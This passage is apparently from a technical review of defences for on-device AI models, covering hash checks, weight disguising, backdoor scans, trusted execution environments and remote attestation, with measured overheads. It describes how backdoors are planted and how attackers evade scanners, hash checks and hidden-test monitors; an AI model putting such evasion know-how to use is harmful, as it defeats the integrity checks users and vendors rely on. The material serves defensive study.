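In *MMGuard*, Hua, Li and Wang measured the overhead of such a check inside Android apps. Hua and Li also helped develop DeepPayload, the attack that inserts a hidden branch into an app's model. MMGuard automatically changes a finished app's model and runtime and repackages the app, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the model or rewrite the app.

The tool protects against tampering and theft in different ways. Against tampering, it stores the hash of the model. When the user first opens the AI feature, the app computes the hash again and stops if the values differ. Against theft, MMGuard generates a table of numbers K from a secret that belongs to the app, and subtracts it from some of the weights W. The file then contains only the disguised weights W′:

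W′ = W − K

During use, the genuine app adds K again to recover W. In a demonstration, the genuine app recognized a dining table and a rocking chair in a picture, while a stolen copy of the model in another app labelled the same picture "purse". When the team replaced the model with an altered one, the app stopped without giving an answer.

The table shows the average time over 50 runs.

| | Start-up, original | Start-up, with MMGuard | Added time per picture |
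|---|---|---|---|
| **InceptionV3** | 1,131 ms | 1,830 ms (+62%) | 3 ms |
| **MobileNet** | 244 ms | 356 ms (+46%) | 2 ms |
| **NasNetMobile** | 441 ms | 677 ms (+54%) | 5 ms |
| **ResNet50** | 1,388 ms | 2,340 ms (+69%) | 16 ms |
| **DenseNet121** | 474 ms | 721 ms (+52%) | 16 ms |

The average start-up delay was 449 milliseconds, an increase of 46 to 69 percent depending on the model. Hashing accounts for only part of this, because the team also altered every layer of a certain type to hide which ones mattered, and this made the files larger and slower to load. An app that only checked a hash would start faster.

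Huang and colleagues' survey reports that MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 43 apps (86 percent), but Hua and colleagues' own demonstration paper gives 37 of 58 (64 percent). The survey's smaller total may leave out apps whose models the tool could not read, which was one reason for failure. Other apps contained unsupported kinds of models or operations. Hua and colleagues expect that developers who apply MMGuard to their own apps could fix most of these problems.

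MMGuard uses MD5, an older hash method. Researchers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, but only by preparing both in advance. Altering an existing model while keeping its hash is much harder, so MD5 is a weak choice but still gives some protection against intruders. A dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless model and a malicious one with the same hash, which is a good reason to use SHA-256 instead.

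A greater weakness is that the app's own code compares the hashes, even if the expected hash and the secret are kept in protected hardware or on a server, as Hua and colleagues suggest. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can analyse that code, repackage the app or interfere with the app while it runs. The published tests do not include an attacker who tries to remove the check, so the 37 protected apps show how widely the tool can be installed but not how many attacks it would stop. MMGuard's hash also covers only the model, so a label list in a separate file would need its own check.

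### Rebuilding files to remove hidden content

A company that downloads a model from a stranger may have no trusted hash for it. As a precaution, the company can treat every file as dangerous and rebuild it with only the parts that a model needs, a method called content disarm and reconstruction. Unlike a virus scanner, this method doesn't have to recognize the malicious part.

In *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) developed such a method for Pickle, a format the programming language Python uses to store data. A Pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it. Researchers have known of this danger since 2011, but Gilkarov and Dubin cite an estimate that about 55 percent of the models on Hugging Face used Pickle or related formats. The site scans these files and labels suspicious ones as unsafe,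 but still lets people download them.

Earlier protective programs allow only functions on an approved list and reject the whole file if it calls any other. The new program also examines how the file would use each function, leaves out forbidden calls and loads the rest. It then saves the model as a clean Pickle file or in SafeTensors, a format without executable instructions. In tests that included real malware from Hugging Face, it disarmed all the malicious files.

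This result applies to code that runs when a model loads. It depends on the approved list, and Gilkarov and Dubin cite a study that bypassed such a list in a similar program from Uber. Common formats for on-device models, such as LiteRT and GGUF, don't use Pickle, so the method mainly protects the developer's computer before the model reaches phones.

Malware hidden among the weights, as in MalModel, needs a different treatment. Gilkarov and Dubin mention two methods from earlier research, changing bits at random and rounding the weights. Suppose someone has hidden a 1,000-byte program in the lowest bit of each of 8,000 weights. Setting those bits at random changes about 4,000 of them and ruins the program, but moves a weight of 0.75 by less than 0.001. Removing malware from higher bits requires larger changes, which could harm the model.

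Rebuilding a file also changes its hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. A company that wants both protections has to check the signature first, then rebuild the file and sign the result itself. None of these steps reliably removes a backdoor from the model's behaviour, because a backdoor can consist of ordinary weights.

### Known questions and the chance of finding a fault

A tester can check a model by asking it questions with known answers. Chrome has a simple version of this test for its language model. Chromium (2024) defines a set of prompts for use after a download, each with text that the reply should contain, ignoring capitalization. For example, the developers could ask for the capital of France and look for "paris". Such a test can reveal a damaged file or a graphics chip that calculates incorrectly, but a deliberately altered model would pass if its replies still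 contained the expected text.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose it affects a share p of all inputs and the tester picks inputs at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault on one input in 1,000, p is 0.001. To find it with 95 percent probability, the tester needs 0.999^n to be at most 0.05, which gives

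n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 tests. The table shows other cases. It assumes 20 milliseconds per picture for a classifier and 1.4 seconds per prompt for a language model, the speed that Fleshman and Lucas measured for Gemini Nano on a laptop.

| Share of inputs with the fault | Tests for 95% detection | Time for a classifier | Time for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 29 | 0.6 seconds | 41 seconds |
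| **1 in 100** | 299 | 6 seconds | 7 minutes |
| **1 in 1,000** | 2,995 | 1 minute | 70 minutes |
| **1 in 1,000,000** | About 3 million | 17 hours | 49 days |

Random testing works well for detecting crude changes. The model that labels every animal "goldfish" fails on the first photo of a dog. It is also easy to detect when someone has removed a language model's refusals. If the altered model answers half of the requests that the original always refuses, ten such requests reveal the change with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 percent. A company could use this test to look for altered models on its laptops.

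Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular three-word phrase, and the tester tries random three-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000³, or one trillion, possible phrases, so finding the right one with 95 percent probability takes about three trillion tests, or some 133,000 years at the laptop's speed. The traffic-sign app can be even harder to test, because if none of the test photos shows the attacker's sticker, p is zero and no number of such photos will reveal the backdoor.

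The formula also applies only if the tester recognizes a fault. Classifiers make ordinary mistakes, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. DeepPayload's branch lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. If a classifier is normally right 91 percent of the time, its score on 1,000 random photos typically varies by 0.9 points by chance, so the loss would be hard to notice. With 10,000 photos the variation shrinks to about 0.3 points, and a careful tester might notice the loss.

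### Fingerprints made from a model's answers

A model fingerprint gets more information from each test. It consists of chosen inputs and the exact outputs that the genuine model gives for them. Someone who can run a model but not read its files can run it on the same inputs and compare its outputs with the stored ones.

Checking a model's scores reveals more than checking only its labels. In the goldfish example, the 5-point edit was too small to change the label on a photo of a red panda, but a tester who knew the original scores would notice the edit from that one photo.

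Many apps display only the label. For these apps, the tester can choose photos on which the top two labels are nearly tied, because a small change in the weights is most likely to change their labels. If an edit changes the label on 5 percent of such photos, a fingerprint of 100 of them detects the edit with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, assuming the changes are independent.

Genuine copies of a model can also give slightly different scores, because chips may round numbers differently and compression changes the model's scores. The tester has to allow for these differences, so an attacker's small edits may go undetected. Someone who learns the test inputs can also program the app to return the expected answers for them. Fingerprints can also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, like DeepPayload's, because every score can stay correct until the trigger appears.

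### Scans for backdoors and malicious code

A backdoor scan searches for a trigger that the tester doesn't already know. For an image classifier, the scanning program takes a set of ordinary photos and, for each label, looks for the smallest pattern that, when added to the photos, makes the model give them all that label. If most labels need a pattern of 2,000 pixels or more but "harmless" needs only 40, the 40-pixel pattern could be the trigger for a backdoor.

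The search uses gradients, so the tester first has to rebuild a phone model in a form that supports them, as REOM does. The search works best when the trigger is a small fixed pattern. The invisible patterns in BARWM differ from one photo to the next, so a search for one common pattern may find nothing. The scan can also raise a false alarm when a model has learned a shortcut for a genuine label, such as recognizing a fish largely by the colour of its scales. Language models are harder to scan because they have no short list of labels and the attacker's target could be any text.

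Another kind of scan examines the code that comes with a model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows how easily an attacker can evade it. The attack disguised malicious code as parts of Hugging Face's official software by imitating their structure, and four scanning tools, Bandit, Semgrep, ModelScan and YARA, raised no alerts. ModelScan examines weight files, so it had little chance of finding an attack in the surrounding code. The other three tools' failures are more worrying, although a test of one attack by the people who designed it doesn't give the tools' general detection rate.

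Accidental damage, such as the random bit flips that LM-Fix detects, is easier to find than deliberate tampering, because an attacker can run a scanner in private and keep changing the model or its code until the alerts stop.

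## Hardware isolation and attestation

A check that runs in ordinary software protects a model only from people who can't change that software. Someone who can edit an app can make its hash check always succeed, as with MMGuard. Moving the check into the operating system protects it from other apps, but not from an owner or intruder who controls the operating system.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps security checks out of reach of someone who controls the device's main operating system. Many phones have TrustZone, a TEE built into Arm-designed processors. The processor switches between two states. In one it runs Android and the apps, and in the other it runs a much smaller operating system with a few trusted programs. A separate circuit reserves parts of the memory for the trusted programs and blocks Android and apps from reading or writing there. An app can ask a trusted program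 to calculate something and receive the result, but even someone with full control of Android can't access the program itself.

An attacker can't simply replace the software in the trusted execution environment (TEE), because the phone checks that software's signature every time it starts. The TEE also has a secret key that Android can't read. A vendor can encrypt a model so that only a trusted program can decrypt it, and anyone who copies the file from the phone's storage gets unreadable data.

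### How much of the model goes inside

Chip makers designed TEEs for small jobs such as storing keys. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure memory of a typical TrustZone device at 10 to 32 megabytes, whereas a language model takes up gigabytes.

Some designs nevertheless run the whole model inside the TEE. T-Slices, a system covered in the survey by Huang and colleagues, cuts each layer into slices that fit in the TEE, loads them one after another and keeps the rest encrypted in ordinary memory. The model's answers stay the same, but the loading takes time. Many such designs also use only the main processor, because the ordinary operating system controls the faster AI chips.

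Other designs put only the sensitive parts of the model in the TEE. DarkneTZ selects the layers that reveal most about private data. TSQP protects far less. It leaves a compressed model's weights outside the TEE as whole numbers, which a fast chip can multiply, and keeps only the size of each rounding step inside. An attacker needs the step sizes to convert the whole numbers back into weights, as the Skyld AI team did with SafetyCore's detector. A stored 7, for example, stands for a weight of 0.14 if the step size is 0.02, but 2.1 if it is 0.3. The vendor has to train the model specially for TSQP. TensorShield instead protects selected tables of weights and runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE designs. It first requires an analysis of the hardware, which takes between 23 minutes and almost an hour and a half.

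A TEE can also disguise the weights and send them to a fast processor outside. In the simplest version, which Soter uses, the TEE multiplies the weights by a secret number and later divides the result by it, an idea similar to DynaMO's. If a weight is 3, the secret number is 7 and the input is 5, the outside processor receives a weight of 21 and returns 105, which the TEE divides by 7 to get the correct result, 15. Restoring results can take up much of the time the fast processor saves. In ArrowCloak, a stronger disguise for language models, it accounts for 41 percent of the running time, according to Huang and colleagues.

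Disguises of this kind have often failed. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of a protected Llama model with eight billion weights, without breaking into the TEE.

### The cost of protecting a whole language model

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report the best measurements for a complete language model. Their system runs the model and its runtime, llama.cpp, inside TrustZone. They first built a simple version with a compressed Llama model of eight billion weights, which needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. Few phones can set aside that much permanently, so the TEE has to claim the memory whenever someone uses the model. Preparing the runtime, claiming the memory, and reading and decrypting the weights took 11.6 seconds. The main processor then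 took 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 words or word fragments.

TZ-LLM shortens the wait by having the device fetch and decrypt the weights for the next layer while it computes the current one. This is possible because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. The device can also leave some weights in secure memory for the next request if other apps don't need the space.

The system also lets the TEE use the device's NPU. The usual driver, the software that operates the NPU, has more than 60,000 lines of code, and putting it all in the TEE would add many possible flaws. Wang and colleagues moved only the part that starts and finishes a calculation, about 1,000 lines, and left scheduling and power management to the ordinary operating system.

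The TZ-LLM paper tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. The table compares TZ-LLM with three alternatives. A token is a word or word fragment.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **An unprotected model that the device loads for each request** | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| **An unprotected model already in memory, short chat messages** | Overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times | 1.3–4.9% slower |
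| **An unprotected model already in memory, longer tasks** | 8.1–21.2% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| **The simple TEE version** | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |

The first row is the fairest comparison for a phone that lacks the memory to keep a large model loaded. The second row is more relevant for an assistant that is always loaded, and a user would notice that delay with every short question. Other programs also ran up to 6.7 percent slower while the model was loading and processing the prompt.

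These figures come from an Orange Pi, a single-board computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues examined a driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and believe they could divide it the same way, but they have not done so.

### Secrecy and alteration

Most TEE designs are meant to keep weights secret. Huang and colleagues list 19 of them, and mark all 19 as stopping model theft but none as stopping backdoors or altered weights. This partly reflects how they classified the designs, because some also detect changes.

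In TZ-LLM, the ordinary operating system reads the model file from storage and could pass forged data to the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the TEE verifies what it receives with checksums, short values computed from the data. Editing the file should therefore cause an error instead of a false answer. But the app that sends the prompt and displays the reply still runs in Android, so someone who controls Android could change the prompt or the answer without altering the model.

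Soter and TSQP address a different risk, that the fast processor outside the TEE returns false results. They mix in hidden test inputs for which the TEE already knows the correct output. Suppose one input in every batch of ten is a test, and an attacker who can't tell which one it is falsifies one result per batch. The chance that the TEE notices within 50 batches is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

The calculation holds only if the attacker cannot recognize the tests. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the device can bypass these checks in both systems.

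Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe IoTCloak, a defense for small chips in sensors and appliances. It uses a hardware feature that reports any attempt to write to the memory holding the model, and the TEE handles the report. IoTCloak also computes SHA-256 hashes of data that the hardware can't monitor. The hashes matter because a bit flip caused by Rowhammer is not an ordinary write and would probably not trigger a report.

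AttestLLM monitors a language model that runs outside the TEE at nearly full speed. Before delivery, the vendor adjusts the weights slightly so that secret test inputs produce a watermark, a recognizable signature, in each layer's output. While the model is in use, the TEE regularly copies randomly chosen layers and checks them for the watermark. If the watermark is missing, the device blocks the model.

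Checking only some layers saves time but gives an attacker a chance to escape detection. If the model has 32 layers, the attacker has replaced one, and the TEE checks four at a time, the attacker passes a single check with a probability of 28/32, or 87.5 percent. After 20 checks, the probability falls to

(28/32)^20 ≈ 6.9%

With a check every 50 tokens, 20 checks take 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long reply. The first check would normally detect that the whole model had been replaced. Zhang and colleagues report that their method adds 62 times less delay than the best earlier one. However, they assume that the operating system is trustworthy and reports changes to the model's memory, so their method does not cover an attacker who has taken over the operating system. A watermark designed to survive small changes might also fail to reveal a single altered bias.

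### Attestation step by step

All these checks take place on the device itself. Attestation allows someone elsewhere to find out what the device is running, through a signed report from its hardware. For example, the employer of the courier who might alter a face-recognition model could give out the day's deliveries only to phones with approved software. This would take five steps:

1. The employer's server sends the phone a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
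2. The phone measures the software it has loaded, which means computing hashes of it.
3. The protected hardware puts the challenge and the measurements into a report and signs it with a secret key.
4. The server verifies the signature, makes sure that the report contains the right challenge, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the server releases the deliveries. In other systems, it releases a key that decrypts a model.

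Suppose the approved measurement is 9d3c and the courier changes one byte of the app. The phone reports a different value, perhaps 41f7, and the server rejects it. If the courier changes the value in the report back to 9d3c, the signature no longer matches. A genuine report from the day before doesn't work either, because it contains the old challenge. For this reason, Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* tells organizations that check such reports to compare the challenge.

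Devices often combine measurements into a running hash as they start up:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Each component measures the next one before starting it, so a changed component alters the running hash before it gets control. Nothing the device loads afterwards can restore the approved value.

A server should make the comparison, as Google (2019) recommends in its sample code for Android. If the phone checked its own report, the courier could alter the checking program.

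### What phones and PCs report today

This arrangement helps the employer only if the measurements include the face-recognition model, and Android's standard report does not include it. According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, the report includes the challenge, the key used to verify the operating system, a hash from the start-up process, the dates of the latest security updates, and the identity of the app that requested it. The report also shows whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked against unapproved systems. It has a hash for the system's own modules but no field for an app's model file.

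Developers who don't want to interpret attestation reports themselves can use Play Integrity, a Google service that turns the reports into simple verdicts. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes the requirements that have applied to these verdicts since May 2025.

| Verdict on the device | What it requires on Android 13 and later | Can a phone with an unlocked bootloader get it? |
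|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | A physical Android device that can produce an attestation | Yes |
| **Device** | A locked bootloader and a certified system from the manufacturer | No |
| **Strong** | The same, plus security updates from the past year for all parts of the system | No |

A separate verdict helps a developer determine whether a request comes from an unmodified app that Google Play recognizes, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. If the courier's model is part of the app package, replacing it means repackaging the app, and the repackaged app should fail this check. The verdict does not cover a model that the app downloads later, because that model is not in the package.

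A developer can partly close this gap by having the app hash its downloaded model and send the hash to the server. Ordinary software computes the hash, but the other verdicts give the server some reason to trust that software.

PCs have a similar gap. Many contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores running hashes of the software that starts the computer and can sign them. The hashing normally ends before the user opens a browser, so it doesn't cover Gemini Nano's weights in a Chrome profile. Apple's App Attest lets a developer's server check that it is dealing with a genuine copy of the developer's app, but it doesn't verify each model the app loads.

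### Reports about a model and its results

Researchers have extended attestation to the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed one system for small devices that signs separate statements about the device and the model, so a server can reject an altered model even if the rest of the device is unaltered.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to compressed models, whose hashes differ from those of the originals. A TEE receives the full-size model, compresses it, hashes both versions and signs the two hashes together. A company can then show that the compressed model on its laptops came from the original, and a tester can tie safety results to the exact version that people use.

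Even a correct report about the model doesn't prove that the model produced a given answer, because malware can ignore the model and send a made-up one. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) provides that proof for microcontrollers, the small chips in devices such as sensors. It signs each result together with the challenge and the identity of the program and model that produced it. The protected program reads the camera directly, so malware can't substitute another picture. The person who checks the result doesn't need to see the picture, which would suit medical images.

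VECODI also lets the vendor limit how often someone may use the model. This makes it harder to train a substitute from the model's answers, and the device's owner can't remove the limit by editing an app. On the test board, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds to each calculation, or 0.07 percent. The result doesn't carry over directly to phones, whose language models are far larger and whose chips work differently.

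### Releasing a model's key

A vendor can use attestation to decide where a model may run. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells isolated computing for AI, published a draft open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is for vendors whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own machines. The vendor encrypts the weights. Both the vendor and the organization that manages the key sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved software.

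The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, explains how a customer's machine obtains a model's key. A service called the key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge. The machine answers with an attestation report that contains a newly created public key. If the report meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the machine with the matching secret key can decrypt it. An attacker who forwards someone else's valid report receives a model key they can't decrypt.

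Siddique ran the public example with two measurements. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused to release it for the other, reporting that the measurement was not in the accepted set. The example used synthetic evidence instead of a hardware report and a placeholder instead of a real key, so it demonstrates the broker's decision but not the hardware protection.

The same caution applies to the 91 public tests. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics chips. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. These are all data-centre machines, not phones or laptops.

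Permission under WCM expires, so the machine has to renew it at set intervals or else stop using the model and erase the key. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026), a post from the same month, recommends a similar "renewable lease", because a device can change after it has passed a check. Renewal is harder without a network connection. Microsoft advises that offline devices check and enforce the rules locally, and postpone risky operations if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

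Microsoft also stresses that attestation of the runtime doesn't replace checking where the model came from. A genuine runtime can still load a poisoned model. Checking the model's origin doesn't show whether the machine running it is compromised, so a vendor needs both a signed record of that origin and a report about the device.

The path to the graphics chip needs protection too. If the TEE covers only the main processor, a hostile driver may still read or change the weights, much as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

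### Physical attacks, flaws and approved software

Physical access weakens these protections. TrustZone doesn't encrypt the memory it reserves, so someone can bypass its isolation by reading the memory chips directly. Wang and colleagues exclude this attack and expect future hardware to prevent it. Owners are more able to carry it out than intruders, who usually work over a network and never hold the device.

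Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on the chips used for this kind of isolation are well documented. An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestation reports can sign false reports that the server can't distinguish from true ones. The remedy is to stop accepting that key once someone discovers the theft. Google says it changes verdicts automatically when it has evidence of a compromised key.

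TEE software can also contain flaws, and larger programs usually have more of them. TZ-LLM treats llama.cpp as trustworthy, although researchers have found memory-safety flaws in it. The checksums should keep out malformed model files, but prompts still come from outside. Wang and colleagues limit the damage by separating the model from the other trusted programs. Kiri and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the code that runs the model out of the most protected area, which reduces the code there by 95.64 percent compared with earlier designs.

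Support is also uneven. Every combination of model format, runtime and AI chip needs its own integration, and Huang and colleagues find no widely adopted system that handles this for app developers. Even a basic requirement, such as a security update from the past year, excludes some phones. Google estimated that this requirement would reduce the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5 percent. A developer who insists on a strong verdict turns away people whose phone manufacturers have stopped supplying updates.

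Attestation, like a signature, also identifies software without showing that it is safe. If the vendor approved a model with a backdoor, every report will still match. Adversarial examples work just as well on a model inside a TEE. Siddique gives the example of an approved program that can export the weights, and can still do so after passing attestation. To limit what a manipulated model can do, Microsoft recommends a separate program with fixed rules that approves or blocks each action the model proposes.

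### Who controls the device

In Pogorelec's article, Siddique says, "WCM protects the model from the customer." Critics of such locks object to this purpose. People who buy a phone or PC expect to decide what runs on it, and attestation lets a company refuse service if they change it.

Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to stop resellers from replacing the language model that a manufacturer installed. A failed check forces the device to reset. The design makes no exception for an owner who prefers a different model, such as one that works better in their language. Hiding the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) also makes it harder for outside researchers to examine a filter the way Guyomard and colleagues examined SafetyCore.

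Google replies, correctly, that Play Integrity itself blocks nothing. It supplies information, and each developer decides how to use it. A developer might require an extra login step on an unverified phone instead of refusing it. This is little help to someone whose bank and employer both require the device verdict, since that person can't avoid the requirement by choosing another app.

The argument for attestation is stronger when other people depend on the device. The courier's employer has a legitimate interest in knowing that the face check is genuine, and the courier is still free to run anything else on a different phone. Attestation can also benefit owners when they want the same thing as the verifier. For example, a company could use it to find out whether an intruder has altered the software on its own laptops.

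Much therefore depends on who chooses the approved values. Android's report can already show that a phone runs a system signed with a key other than the manufacturer's. A server could accept such a system if the phone's owner had registered the key, and would still detect if an intruder replaced the system. Play Integrity's device verdict doesn't allow this, because it requires a certified system from the manufacturer.
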